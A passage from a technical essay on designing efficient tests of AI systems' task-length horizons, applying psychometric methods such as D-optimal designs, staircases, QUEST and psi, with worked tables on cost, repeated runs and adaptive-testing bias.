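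Item response theory uses the same formula, with an item's discrimination in place of the slope. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to choosing test items for language models. The items' difficulties are estimated from other systems' results, which can make each run more informative. In the earlier example of easy, average and hard tasks, the slope was 1.5 for tasks of one kind and 0.75 for the mixture, so a tester who knows which kind each task is can get four times as much information from a run with even odds. That information is about the system's ability, but converting ability into hours also requires knowing how difficulty relates to human time, and more runs by the same system do little to improve that knowledge.

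### Threshold and slope together

A tester who wants an 80% horizon as well as a 50% one has to estimate both the threshold and the slope. Statisticians often do this with a D-optimal design, which minimizes the joint region of uncertainty for the two quantities. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, show that for a logistic curve this design puts half the trials where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. The table compares it with designs for estimating only one of the quantities. Each percentage in the table is relative to the best possible design for that quantity.

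| Success rates on the chosen tasks | Information about threshold | Information about slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 100% | 0% |
| 18% and 82%, half each | 58% | 79% |
| 8% and 92%, half each | 31% | 100% |

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the middle design as bracketing the steep part of the curve. For a system with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the bracket consists of 40-minute and 24-hour tasks. The best tasks for estimating the slope alone would take 15 minutes and 64 hours, but 64 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's suite.

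Such a design is only optimal if the tester already knows the curve. Atkinson and Woods calculated what happens when the assumed slope is wrong. If the true curve is half as steep as assumed, the design is 75% as efficient as the best one, so it needs a third more trials for the same precision. If the true curve is twice as steep as assumed, efficiency falls to 58%. When the slope is wrong by a factor of four, efficiency is 42% if the true curve is shallower than assumed and 6% if it is steeper. Assuming too shallow a slope is the worse mistake because it places the tasks so far apart that nearly every result can be predicted in advance. A tester unsure of the slope should therefore risk placing the tasks too close together rather than too far apart.

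The length of the longest available task also limits the design, and Atkinson and Woods note that half the trials may then belong at that limit. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the ideal upper point would be at 71 hours. If no task is longer than 30 hours, the best available design puts half the runs on 30-hour tasks, which the system passes 31% of the time, and half on tasks of about 80 minutes, which it passes 87% of the time. This design is 94% as efficient as the ideal one. The limit on length therefore hardly matters if half of the tasks are that long, but only a small fraction of the tasks in METR's suite are.

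Testing at only two task lengths cannot show whether the curve has the right shape, because some logistic curve fits any two success rates exactly. *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) shows that a D-optimal design for a curve with two parameters never needs more than three difficulty levels. Checking the shape or guarding against a bad initial guess about the curve requires additional levels.

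A suite for many AI systems needs tasks of widely varying difficulty, because a task that is too easy for one system may be ideal for another. If tasks are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 seconds to 30 hours, and a system's horizon is in the middle of that range, then at a slope of 0.6 the tester needs about 2.3 times as many tasks to locate the 50% horizon as with perfect placement. That seems reasonable for a suite that also measures the slope, tests the curve's shape and can be reused. Adaptive procedures try to avoid the extra tasks by finding each system's most informative tasks during the test.

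### Guessing and lopsided curves

When a test taker can pass by guessing, the most informative tasks are easier ones. Results on very hard tasks no longer depend on ability, but they remain noisy because some guesses succeed and others fail. On very easy tasks, the noise disappears as the curve flattens.

The psychoacoustician David Green called the best place to test the sweet point. Shen and Richards give Green's 1993 formula for a logistic curve without lapses:

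best success rate = (2g + 1 + √(1 + 8g)) / (3 + √(1 + 8g))

Here g is the guess rate. With no guessing, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. It gives 68% for multiple-choice questions with four options and 81% for questions with two. The best tasks are harder than these rates suggest, because some of the successes are guesses. With four options and a slope of 0.6, the best tasks are about 30% shorter than the length at which F, the underlying curve without guesses, equals one half.

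Moving to the sweet point makes up for only part of the information lost to guessing. Even there, a four-option test needs 1.6 times as many trials as a test without guessing, and a two-option test needs 2.8 times as many. This is a good reason to prefer tasks where a system has to write working code over tasks where it picks an answer.

In practice, the target does not need to be exact. *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures*, a study of hearing tests on smartphones, used a sweet point of 63.1% in a yes-or-no task and allowed for false alarm rates of up to 10%. The formula gives 59% for a false alarm rate of 10%, but the difference is negligible because information changes very slowly near its peak.

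Lapses shift the sweet point in the opposite direction from guessing. By symmetry, a lapse rate of 5% with no guessing lowers it from 50% to about 45%. Shen and Richards confirmed in simulations that estimating the lapse rate still requires some very easy trials.

The most informative success rate also depends on the shape of the curve. In *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, King-Smith and colleagues (1994) used a Weibull curve for visual detection, with a guess rate of 3% and a lapse rate of 1%. Trials were most informative at a success rate of 78%, even with so little guessing, and at 90% when there were two options. The researchers warn that such a rate is best for long series of trials near the threshold and may not be best for a short test, which starts with little information about where the threshold is.

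For AI systems, the Weibull curve slopes the other way because success falls as tasks get longer, so the most informative tasks are those a system passes about 20% of the time. With the shape of 0.6 that Ord found typical, these tasks are four times as long as the 50% horizon. Testers can't be sure which task length is most informative, because the data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is correct. But if the curve is a Weibull, tasks at the 50% horizon still provide 74% as much information about its position as the best tasks do.

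### The price of a higher success level

Psychologists have a measure for the cost of precision called the sweat factor. According to Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, M. M. Taylor and C. Douglas Creelman introduced it in 1967. It is the number of trials multiplied by the variance of the threshold estimate, which is the square of the standard error. A method with half the sweat factor of another reaches the same precision with half the trials. Taylor later proposed an ideal value as a standard of comparison:

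ideal sweat factor = q × (1 − q) / steepness²

Here q is the success level that defines the threshold, and steepness is how much the probability of success changes per unit of difficulty at the threshold. On a logistic curve, steepness equals slope × q × (1 − q), so the ideal sweat factor is 1 / (slope² × q × (1 − q)). This is one divided by the information in a single trial at the threshold.

Measuring an 80% horizon therefore takes about 1.6 times (0.25/0.16) as many trials as measuring a 50% horizon to the same relative precision. A 90% horizon takes 2.8 times as many and a 99% horizon 25 times as many. These figures apply when the tester runs all the trials at the threshold being measured.

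Testing at the threshold itself is the best plan for success levels up to about 92%. Above that, a tester who trusts the logistic curve can use fewer trials by testing two groups of tasks, with success rates of 92% and 8%, and extrapolating from the fitted curve. For a 99% horizon, about three quarters of the trials should go to the 92% group. The next table gives the smallest number of independent tasks that matches the precision of 50 tasks at the 50% level, when both threshold and slope are unknown.

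| Success level | Tasks relative to 50% level | Number of tasks | Best success rates to test at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 78 | 80% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 139 | 90% |
| 95% | 4.9 | 247 | 92%, with some at 8% |
| 99% | 12 | 601 | 92%, with a quarter at 8% |

All of these rows assume the tester starts with a good idea of where the right tasks are. The last row also requires the logistic shape to be exactly right out to 99%. If it is, 601 tasks give a 99% horizon accurate to within a factor of 1.9 at a slope of 0.6. If the true curve is a Weibull, the estimate will be wrong by much more than the interval suggests.

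Using fewer tasks can also mean far more work. For a system with a four-hour horizon, the 601 tasks would include about 144 that take a person 64 hours each, because tasks that the system usually fails help to determine the slope. Testing directly at the 99% horizon would take about 1,260 tasks, but each would take a person only 71 seconds, or 25 hours in total. The direct test also depends much less on the rest of the curve. But realistic tasks this short are hard to write, and because only a dozen or so failures are expected, a few broken tasks would distort the count.

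A tester can avoid running the extra tasks that high success levels require by taking the slope from other data. With a known slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and 50 tasks are enough for both. Psychologists often do this. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth perception, explain that researchers fix the slope because estimating it takes many more trials, but that a wrong value can bias the threshold. If a tester assumes a slope of 0.6 for an AI system and the true slope is 0.5, the 80% horizon comes out 1.4 times too long and the 99% horizon 2.9 times too long. Running more tasks at the 50% horizon would not reduce either error.

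### When longer tasks cost more

So far we have treated every run as equally expensive, but a 24-hour task generally costs much more to run than a 15-minute one, and more to time with human testers. If cost is proportional to task length, the most informative task no longer gives the most information per dollar.

When an AI system nearly always passes tasks of a given length, halving that length halves the cost of a run and multiplies the odds of failure by e^(−slope). Because failures are rare, the information from a run falls by almost the same factor. At a slope of 0.6, that factor is 0.55, so a run provides about 55% of the information at half the cost. The two effects balance at a slope of ln 2, or 0.693, where e^(−slope) is one half. Closer to the horizon, halving the length loses proportionally less information, and for tasks longer than the horizon it gains some. At any slope below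 0.69, information per unit of cost therefore keeps rising without limit as tasks get shorter.

With a steeper curve, there is a definite best success rate:

best success rate per unit of cost = 1/2 + 0.347 / slope

For a slope of 0.9, the formula gives 89%. But the slopes of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all below 0.69, so for these systems the formula gives no answer below 100%. Taken literally, this would mean using the shortest tasks that anyone can write.

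The next table shows why this would be a mistake. In it, the true horizon is four hours and the tester assumes a slope of 0.6. The second column gives the number of independent tasks needed to match the precision of 50 four-hour tasks. The last two columns give the horizon the tester would find, ignoring random error, if the assumed curve were slightly wrong. In the first of these, the system also fails 0.5% of tasks through lapses. In the second, its true slope is 0.5.

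| Task length | Tasks needed | Total task length | Estimate with 0.5% lapses | Estimate if slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | 200 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 1 hour | 70 | 70 hours | 3.9 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 15 minutes | 164 | 41 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 minute | about 1,460 | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 1 second | about 49,700 | 14 hours | 7 minutes | 49 minutes |

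The one-second tasks have only 7% of the total length of the four-hour tasks, but occasional lapses can badly distort an estimate based on them. Under the assumed curve, the system would fail only 12 or 13 of them, and the estimate of a four-hour horizon would depend entirely on that number. A lapse rate of 0.5% would add about 250 failures, which would make the fitted horizon too short. This error is realistic, since AI systems do sometimes fail very short tasks. A statistical interval would not reveal it, because the interval measures chance variation around the assumed curve, not errors in the curve itself.

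Moderately short tasks are a better compromise. Seventy one-hour tasks take about a third as much total time as 50 four-hour tasks, and neither fault in the table shifts the estimate by more than about 20%. Using 15-minute tasks saves more time, but a wrong slope then shifts the estimate a good deal. The estimate also depends on how difficulty changes between the length of the tasks and the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a straight line from one-minute tasks to a four-hour horizon would cross the region where difficulty is least like a straight line.

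Fixed costs also favour longer tasks. Someone has to write each task, build its environment and check its scoring, however short the task is. If this work costs as much as one hour of task length, the best length for a system with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 is about 56 minutes, where the system succeeds 78% of the time. If it costs as much as ten hours, the best length is about 2.4 hours.

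Balkır and colleagues include cost differently. To rank several language models, their method repeatedly chooses which one to test next by dividing the expected reduction in uncertainty by the price of running the model. A cheap model therefore gets more items than an expensive one when the two are hard to tell apart. But the method assigns each model the same price for every item. That may be adequate for short questions and summaries, but not for a suite in which one task takes seconds and another takes 30 hours.

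### New tasks or repeated runs

Repeating existing tasks is the easiest way to get more runs, but it adds little information because repeated runs on one task usually give the same result. If the correlation between runs is 0.7, two runs are equivalent to 1.2 independent runs, eight are equivalent to about 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 1.4.

For the same 50 tasks at the horizon, with a slope of 0.6, one run on each gives a 95% interval of a factor of 1.9 each way. Eight runs on each, 400 in total, narrow this to a factor of 1.7, and unlimited repeats would leave it at 1.7. One run on each of 400 independent tasks would give a factor of 1.25. For a four-hour horizon, 400 runs give an interval of 2.3 to 6.9 hours on 50 tasks and 3.2 to 5 hours on 400 tasks.

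Tasks in the same family also share some of their difficulty, so a test has fewer independent tasks than its total number of tasks. METR's weights count a family of twenty as about 4.5 tasks. The formula for equivalent independent runs gives the same figure if results within the family have a correlation of 0.18. The weights count a family of four as two tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. A tester who wants a narrower interval should therefore look for new kinds of task before adding variants of old ones.

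Repeats can still be worth buying when new tasks are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

runs per task = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − correlation) / correlation)

With a correlation of 0.7, eight runs per task are the best choice if a new task costs about 150 times as much as a run. That ratio is plausible for a task that took someone days to write and several professionals hours to complete. But testers use each task on many AI systems, and each system needs its own runs. If testers spread the cost of a task over 26 systems, the number Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the best number of runs per task drops from eight to one or two.

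Running each task only once gives no information about how strongly repeated runs agree. Measuring that agreement requires a second run on at least some of the tasks.

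## How do adaptive procedures choose the next task?

The most informative tasks are close to an AI system's horizon, so a tester would need to know the horizon already to design the best test. An adaptive procedure starts from a rough guess and uses each result to choose a better task for the next run. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, thought that placing trials well mattered more than analysing them with sophisticated statistics.

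The AI examples below are original calculations for hypothetical systems. They use a slope of 0.6, the usual value in METR's data, unless stated otherwise.

### Staircases

The simplest adaptive procedure is the up-and-down rule, which the statisticians Dixon and Mood described in 1948. The next task is one step longer after a pass and one step shorter after a failure. The test therefore settles around the task length at which passes and failures are equally common, which is the 50% horizon. Psychologists call the procedure a staircase because of the shape it makes on a chart.

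The table shows a staircase procedure on tasks that are 15 minutes to 16 hours long. Each step doubles or halves the task length, and every run uses a new task.

| Runs | Task lengths | Results | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours | Four passes, then a failure | 4 hours |
| 6 | 2 hours | Pass | 2 hours |
| 7–8 | 4 hours, 8 hours | Pass, failure | 8 hours |
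| 9–10 | 4 hours, 2 hours | Failure, pass | 2 hours |
| 11–13 | 4 hours, 8 hours, 16 hours | Two passes, then a failure | 16 hours |
| 14–15 | 8 hours, 4 hours | Failure, pass | 4 hours |

Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight turning points and averaging them. The average of these six is 4.5 hours on a logarithmic scale. In simulations that Levitt cites, averaging turning points was more precise than maximum likelihood in tests of fewer than 30 trials, provided the curve was symmetric.

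Fifteen runs still give only a rough estimate of a horizon. Even if all 15 tasks had been exactly at the horizon, the 95% interval would extend a factor of 3.2 each way, from 1.4 to 14.5 hours. The staircase does place tasks well, though. In a long test with these steps, about 73% of the tasks would be within a factor of two of the horizon, and the test would give about 87% of the information that perfect placement would.

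Step size matters most at the start, because a staircase that begins far from the threshold wastes many trials getting there if its steps are small. One remedy is to shrink the steps as the test goes on, so that the second is half the size of the first, the third is a third the size of the first, and so on. Levitt gives a formula for the best first step, which for an AI system with a slope of 0.6 comes to 3.3 doublings. The first step would therefore change the task length about tenfold, the second about threefold and the tenth by only 26%. A first step that is too big is safer than one that is too small, because twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while half the best size removes nearly all of it.

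### Staircases for other success levels

Levitt's transformed rules find other points on the curve by requiring more than one pass before the test gets harder. In the two-pass version, the tester moves to a longer task after the system passes two in a row of the same length, and to a shorter one after any failure.

If the chance of passing a task of that length is p, the chance of two passes in a row is p². Two outcomes make the next task easier: an immediate failure, with probability 1 − p, and a pass followed by a failure, with probability p × (1 − p). Together they have probability 1 − p². The staircase settles where harder and easier steps are equally likely:

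p² = 1 − p², so p² = 1/2 and p = 70.7%

A staircase that requires three passes in a row before each harder step settles where p³ = 1/2, which is a success rate of 79.4%, close to the 80% level that METR reports. Higher levels quickly become impractical. Settling at 99% would require 69 passes in a row before each harder step.

If the rule is reversed, so that one pass makes the next task harder but it takes two failures in a row to make it easier, the staircase settles at 29.3%. A tester can switch at random between this staircase and the 70.7% one, and estimate the slope of the curve from the distance between the difficulties where they settle. Levitt tried this with five listeners who judged whether speech came from the left or the right. A pair of staircases further apart, at 15.9% and 84.1%, needed about 30% fewer trials to estimate the spread of the curve with the same precision. Those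 levels are close to the 17.6% and 82.4% of the D-optimal design.

Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, found a simpler way to reach any success level. Every result changes the difficulty, as in the original up-and-down rule, but the steps after passes and failures have different sizes. The staircase is in balance when the average movement is zero:

p × harder step = (1 − p) × easier step

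The step to an easier task must therefore be p / (1 − p) times as large as the step to a harder one. The ratio is three to one for a 75% threshold and four to one for 80%. To find an 80% horizon, a tester could make tasks 19% longer after each pass (a quarter of a doubling on a log scale) and halve their length after each failure.

Weighted steps also make better use of the results. Under the three-pass rule, two passes followed by a failure have the same effect as an immediate failure, even though the passes are evidence that the task was not too hard. In Kaernbach's simulations of a two-option test, weighted steps needed about 10% fewer trials than the two-pass rule and were less affected by a poorly chosen step size.

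Few task suites have tasks whose lengths are only 19% apart. Kaernbach describes an earlier variant that avoids small steps by raising the difficulty after only some passes. With equal steps up and down, a staircase that gets harder after a random third of passes and easier after every failure settles at a 75% success rate. Using a random quarter of passes would give 80%. The added randomness makes the method slightly less efficient.

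### Bayesian methods

A staircase chooses the next task from the last few results and ignores everything before them. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses the whole record. It keeps a list of possible thresholds, each with a probability, and updates every probability after each trial using Bayes' theorem:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the observed result if that threshold were correct

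The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the tester finishes by rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities come from what the tester already knows. King-Smith and colleagues based theirs for visual tests on 18,944 thresholds from their own laboratory. For a new AI system, a tester could start from the horizons of its predecessors and how fast those horizons have grown.

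The next table works through one update on a coarse grid of five possible horizons. The system has just passed a four-hour task.

| Possible horizon | Old probability | Chance of passing a 4-hour task | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 23% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 35% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 50% | 20.0% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 65% | 12.9% | 26% |
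| 16 hours | 10% | 77% | 7.7% | 15% |

The products add up to 50%, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the new probabilities. The chance that the horizon is eight hours or more has risen from 30% to 41%.

QUEST places each trial at the most probable threshold. On this grid, that is still four hours, so the system's next task would also take four hours. A variant called ZEST instead uses the average of the distribution, which has moved to five hours when calculated on a logarithmic scale. King-Smith and colleagues calculated the precision of both for tests of up to 20 trials and found that using the average was more precise. Choosing the trial expected to leave the smallest variance was slightly more precise still. The tester can also use the distribution to decide when to stop, for instance once its variance falls below a chosen limit.

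QUEST estimates only a threshold and takes the slope as given. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates both. Its grid has an entry for each combination of threshold and slope, and it chooses trials to reduce entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is:

entropy = −sum of probability × log₂(probability)

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain, and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. Before each trial, the procedure looks one step ahead, as *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* describes:

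1. For each available task, calculate the chance of a pass, averaged over the grid.
2. Work out what the grid's probabilities would become after a pass, and what they would become after a failure.
3. Calculate the entropy of each of these two distributions.
4. Average the two entropies, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure.
5. Run the task with the lowest average.

On the coarse grid above, the entropy before the first run is 2.12 bits. A four-hour task would reduce it by 0.07 bits on average, and a 15-minute task by 0.025. A yes-or-no result can give at most one bit, so each run reveals little even when the task is well chosen.

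The best choice of task changes when the tester is unsure of the slope rather than the horizon. Suppose the tester knows that the horizon is four hours but not whether the slope is 0.4 or 0.9. A four-hour task gives no information about the slope, because the chance of passing is 50% either way. A 15-minute task has a success rate of 83% with the shallow slope and 97% with the steep one, so it gives 0.045 bits of information on average. When both the horizon and the slope are uncertain, psi runs some tasks near the horizon and others well away from it in order to estimate both.

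*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) generalises this further by allowing any number of curve parameters, any number of possible outcomes, and stimuli that vary in more than one way. Like psi, and unlike the original QUEST, it selects trials by entropy. Someone testing an AI system could use it with graded scores instead of passes and failures, or with tasks that vary in both length and kind of work.

### Deciding which quantities matter

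A procedure designed to reduce all uncertainty can use trials to measure things the tester does not care about. The usual example is the lapse rate. Fixing it at a wrong value biases the threshold, but measuring it for its own sake wastes many trials on very easy stimuli.

In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins proposes a compromise called psi-marginal, first published in 2013. The grid includes the lapse rate, so the procedure accounts for uncertainty about it. But before calculating the entropy, it sums the probabilities over all lapse rates, which leaves a distribution over threshold and slope only. It then runs a very easy trial only when that is the best way to learn about the threshold or slope. A tester who wants only the threshold can also sum over the slope. In Prins's simulations, this changed where the method placed its trials and made the threshold estimate more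 precise and the slope estimate less precise.

*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the best trials depend on the goal. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated experiments to choose trials and estimate the results. Users can tell the network which parameters to target. The researchers compared it with QUEST+, which targeted all four parameters of the curve, and with psi-marginal, which, like the network, could target just some of them.

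ALINE, psi-marginal and QUEST+ performed about equally well when the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope, and ALINE placed its trials near the estimated threshold. When the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, ALINE moved to extreme stimuli, where an error is more likely to be a lapse than a failure of perception. ALINE and psi-marginal estimated these rates much better than QUEST+, which kept choosing trials that were mostly informative about the threshold and slope. ALINE's advantage over psi-marginal was that it chose trials about ten times faster, which matters little for AI tasks that run for hours. Users also have to retrain ALINE's network if they want to start from different prior assumptions.

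Evaluators of AI systems should decide what to report before choosing a procedure. A test designed to estimate the 50% horizon will measure the 80% horizon poorly, because that depends on the slope of the success curve, and will provide almost no information about failures on easy tasks.

### How many trials adaptive testing saves

Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, compared QUEST with a fixed design of five evenly spaced levels. In their simulations, the experimenter's first guess at the threshold had a typical error of 6 decibels. QUEST needed only a fifth to two fifths as many trials as the fixed design for the same precision, even when the fixed design used its best spacing, 4 decibels between levels. With narrower spacing, the threshold often lay outside the tested range. With 4-decibel spacing, it usually lay inside, but at least one of the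 five levels was too easy or too hard to be useful.

QUEST was also about twice as efficient as a two-pass staircase with a curve fitted to the results. When the researchers instead averaged the staircase's last four turning points, as many laboratories did, the staircase was no better than the fixed design. The choice of analysis can therefore cancel the advantage of adaptive placement.

Earlier simulations by Simpson (1988) had found fixed levels to be as efficient as adaptive ones. Watson and Fitzhugh attributed this result to how Simpson chose the fixed levels. Their range always contained the true threshold, and it was narrow only when its centre was close to the threshold. An experimenter would have to know the threshold in advance to choose levels this way.

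*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger advantage for more recent methods, based on simulated tests of depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. At 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as a fixed design, measured by the spread of the middle half of the estimates. If that spread shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, the fixed design would need about 13 times as many trials to match it. Psi-marginal, set to reduce uncertainty only about the threshold, also needed about half as many trials as the ordinary psi method.

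The fixed design in this comparison was weak. Its nine levels covered a 3,000-fold range of stimuli because Chopin and colleagues wanted a quick test that would work for both healthy people and patients. They note that experimenters would normally concentrate the levels around the likely threshold.

A good fixed design narrows the gap more when the curve is shallow compared with the tester's uncertainty. Watson and Fitzhugh's simulated observer was right 99% of the time at only 3.4 decibels above the threshold, so a 6-decibel error in the first guess could make a trial useless. A wrong guess matters much less with the success curves of AI systems. The table shows how many times more tasks a tester needs when every task is at the guessed horizon and the guess is wrong.

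| Error in the guessed horizon | Slope of 0.6 | Slope of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Factor of 4 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Factor of 8 | 2.1 times | 23 times |
| Factor of 16 | 3.3 times | 101 times |

With a slope of 0.6, a guess at the system's horizon that is off by a factor of four still gives tasks that the system passes 23% or 77% of the time. A perfect adaptive procedure could save only 29% of the runs needed with that guess. It could save more than half of the runs needed with a suite of tasks spread evenly from 3 seconds to 30 hours, but most of that saving comes from leaving out tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. A tester who can roughly predict the horizon from earlier systems can leave those tasks out without an adaptive procedure. The case for adaptive testing is much stronger with a slope of 1.5, which a tester might get by knowing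 how hard each task is for AI systems as well as how long it takes people.

Estimating a slope takes many trials under any procedure. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that an entropy-based method needed about 30 trials to estimate the threshold and about 500 to estimate the slope with comparable accuracy. For an AI system, a tester who already knew the horizon would need about 230 independent tasks of the best possible lengths to estimate a slope of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.06. METR's whole suite has about that many tasks, and half of the tasks needed would have to take people 64 hours.

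### What the methods assume

The procedures differ in what they take for granted about the success curve and in the tasks they need.

| Method | What it estimates | Assumption about the curve | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down rule | 50% threshold | Success falls as tasks get harder | Evenly spaced lengths |
| Levitt's rules | Thresholds at 70.7%, 79.4% and certain other levels | Success falls as tasks get harder | Evenly spaced lengths, with several tasks at each |
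| Kaernbach's weighted steps | Threshold at any level | Success falls as tasks get harder | Finely spaced lengths |
| QUEST | One threshold | Known shape and slope | Tasks near the current estimate |
| Psi, psi-marginal, QUEST+ | Threshold, slope and other parameters | Known formula, unknown parameters | Tasks both near the estimate and far from it |

According to Levitt, the only essential requirement for a staircase is that success rises or falls steadily. Bayesian methods can also fail badly when it doesn't. For example, some people can judge moderate differences in depth but not very large ones, so their success rate rises and then falls. When Chopin and colleagues simulated such people, every method that assumed a steady rise overestimated the threshold, typically by more than 4,000%. Average success for AI systems does fall with task length, but a staircase would wander over the whole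 of Nguyen and Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, because steps in either direction there barely change the chance of a pass.

**A stable test taker.** Of the assumptions behind adaptive procedures, AI systems best meet the one that the test taker does not change during the test. People tire, learn and lose concentration. An AI system does none of these things if its developer does not change it, each run starts afresh, and the tester keeps the tools and instructions the same. A staircase can follow a person's threshold as it drifts, which Levitt counts among its main advantages, but this is of little use for a fixed AI system.

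**Independent trials.** People's answers also depend on what came before. *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) lists earlier stimuli and responses among the influences on a decision. For one of Levitt's listeners, the 50% threshold differed by about 1 decibel depending on whether the previous answer was "yes" or "no". Listeners can also work out the staircase's rule and anticipate the next tone. These effects don't occur with fresh runs of an AI system, because each run carries over nothing from the last.

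Repeated runs on the same task are far from independent, which can change the success level at which a staircase settles. Suppose a tester uses the three-pass rule to find a 79.4% horizon and runs one task up to three times at each length. If the correlation between runs is 0.75, roughly what it was for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, the staircase settles at about 59% instead, and the resulting horizon is three times too long.

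Bayesian methods become overconfident for the same reason. If the system on the coarse grid passes the same four-hour task eight times, and the procedure treats the runs as independent, the probability that the horizon is eight hours or more rises to 92%. If the system always gives the same result on that task, the correct figure is still the 41% reached after the first pass. A procedure that stops at a set level of certainty would stop much too early. To avoid this, the procedure has to use a new task for every run or include the correlation between repeated runs in its update formula.

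Adaptive procedures need a continuous supply of difficulty levels. A hearing test can play a sound at any loudness as many times as needed, but a suite of AI tasks is finite, and adaptive procedures use up the tasks near the system's horizon first. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, a 50-run staircase in which each step doubles or halves the task length would need about 36 different tasks of between 6 and 24 hours. METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

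Tasks of the same length also vary so much in difficulty that doubling the length may lead to an easier task. A staircase still settles at the marginal horizon if the tester draws each task at random from all those of the required length. If the tester picks tasks by hand or keeps reusing a few, the result applies only to those tasks.

A laboratory can run hundreds of AI tasks at the same time, but a staircase has to wait for each result before starting the next run. Testing in two batches would give most of the benefit of adapting while still running tasks in parallel. A first batch of fifteen tasks, spread evenly from 3 seconds to 30 hours, would locate a four-hour horizon with a standard error of roughly 1.4 doublings. If the second batch were all at that estimated horizon, its tasks would provide on average about 87% as much information as tasks at the true one. Borst and Goedegebure's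 hearing test also used two stages.

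## When does adaptive testing bias the result?

Suppose an AI system passes half of all one-hour tasks. A tester gives it new one-hour tasks one at a time, stops at the first failure, and records the share it passed. The table shows the expected results if 1,600 testers do this independently.

| Result | Tests | Passes | Runs | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0% |
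| One pass, then a failure | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| Two passes, then a failure | 200 | 400 | 600 | 67% |
| Three passes, then a failure | 100 | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Four or more passes, then a failure | 100 | 500 | 600 | 83% on average |

The average of the 1,600 recorded rates is 31%. Half of the testers see a failure on their first run, stop, and record 0%, and each of these one-run tests counts as much in the average as a luckier tester's long test. Dividing total passes by total runs gives 1,600 out of 3,200, which is the correct 50%.

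Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, give a formula for this kind of error:

bias = −covariance(number of runs, observed success rate) / average number of runs

The covariance is positive if tests with higher observed success rates tend to be longer. Here it is 0.39 and the average test has two runs, so the bias is −0.19, which is the gap between 50% and 31%. In a fixed design, the number of runs does not depend on the results, so the covariance and the bias are zero.

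The maximum likelihood estimate does not depend on why a test stopped. If each run passes with probability p, the probability of k passes followed by a failure is p^k × (1 − p), whether the tester stopped at the first failure or planned k + 1 runs from the start. A rule for stopping or for choosing the next task leaves this function of p unchanged, as long as the rule uses only results already seen. Kristensen and colleagues show that the same is true of staircases, so testers can fit adaptive data with the usual methods and expect an accurate estimate from a large data set.

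Adaptive testing can bias the estimate when the data set is small. The most likely value of p after one of these short tests is still k / (k + 1), but that value averages 31%. If a tester combines ten such tests, the estimate averages 47.5%.

The raw success rate in an adaptive test is also a poor measure of ability, because stronger test takers get harder tasks. It may also differ from the rate the test was designed to produce. *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (Hirose, 2025) describes mathematics exercises for undergraduates that match each question to the student's estimated ability. In theory, students should get about half of the questions right, but only 35% of 138,143 responses were correct. Sessions had only five or seven questions, too few to find each student's level, and abandoned questions counted as wrong.

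The calculations in the rest of this section are original unless a source is named, and they use a slope of 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

### Slopes that are too steep

A staircase usually estimates the 50% horizon well but makes the success curve look too steep. Suppose an AI system has a four-hour horizon and passes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. After the system passes a one-hour task, the staircase moves to longer tasks and may never return. After a failure, it drops to a 30-minute task, which the system will probably pass, and then goes back to a one-hour task.

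In the simplest version, the tester runs a second one-hour task only if the system failed the first. The observed success rate on one-hour tasks then averages 86%, because a second task can offset an unlucky failure but not a lucky pass. On 16-hour tasks, the tester runs a second task only after a pass, and the observed rate averages 14%. A curve through these two points has a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.6, but it still crosses 50% at four hours because the two errors cancel.

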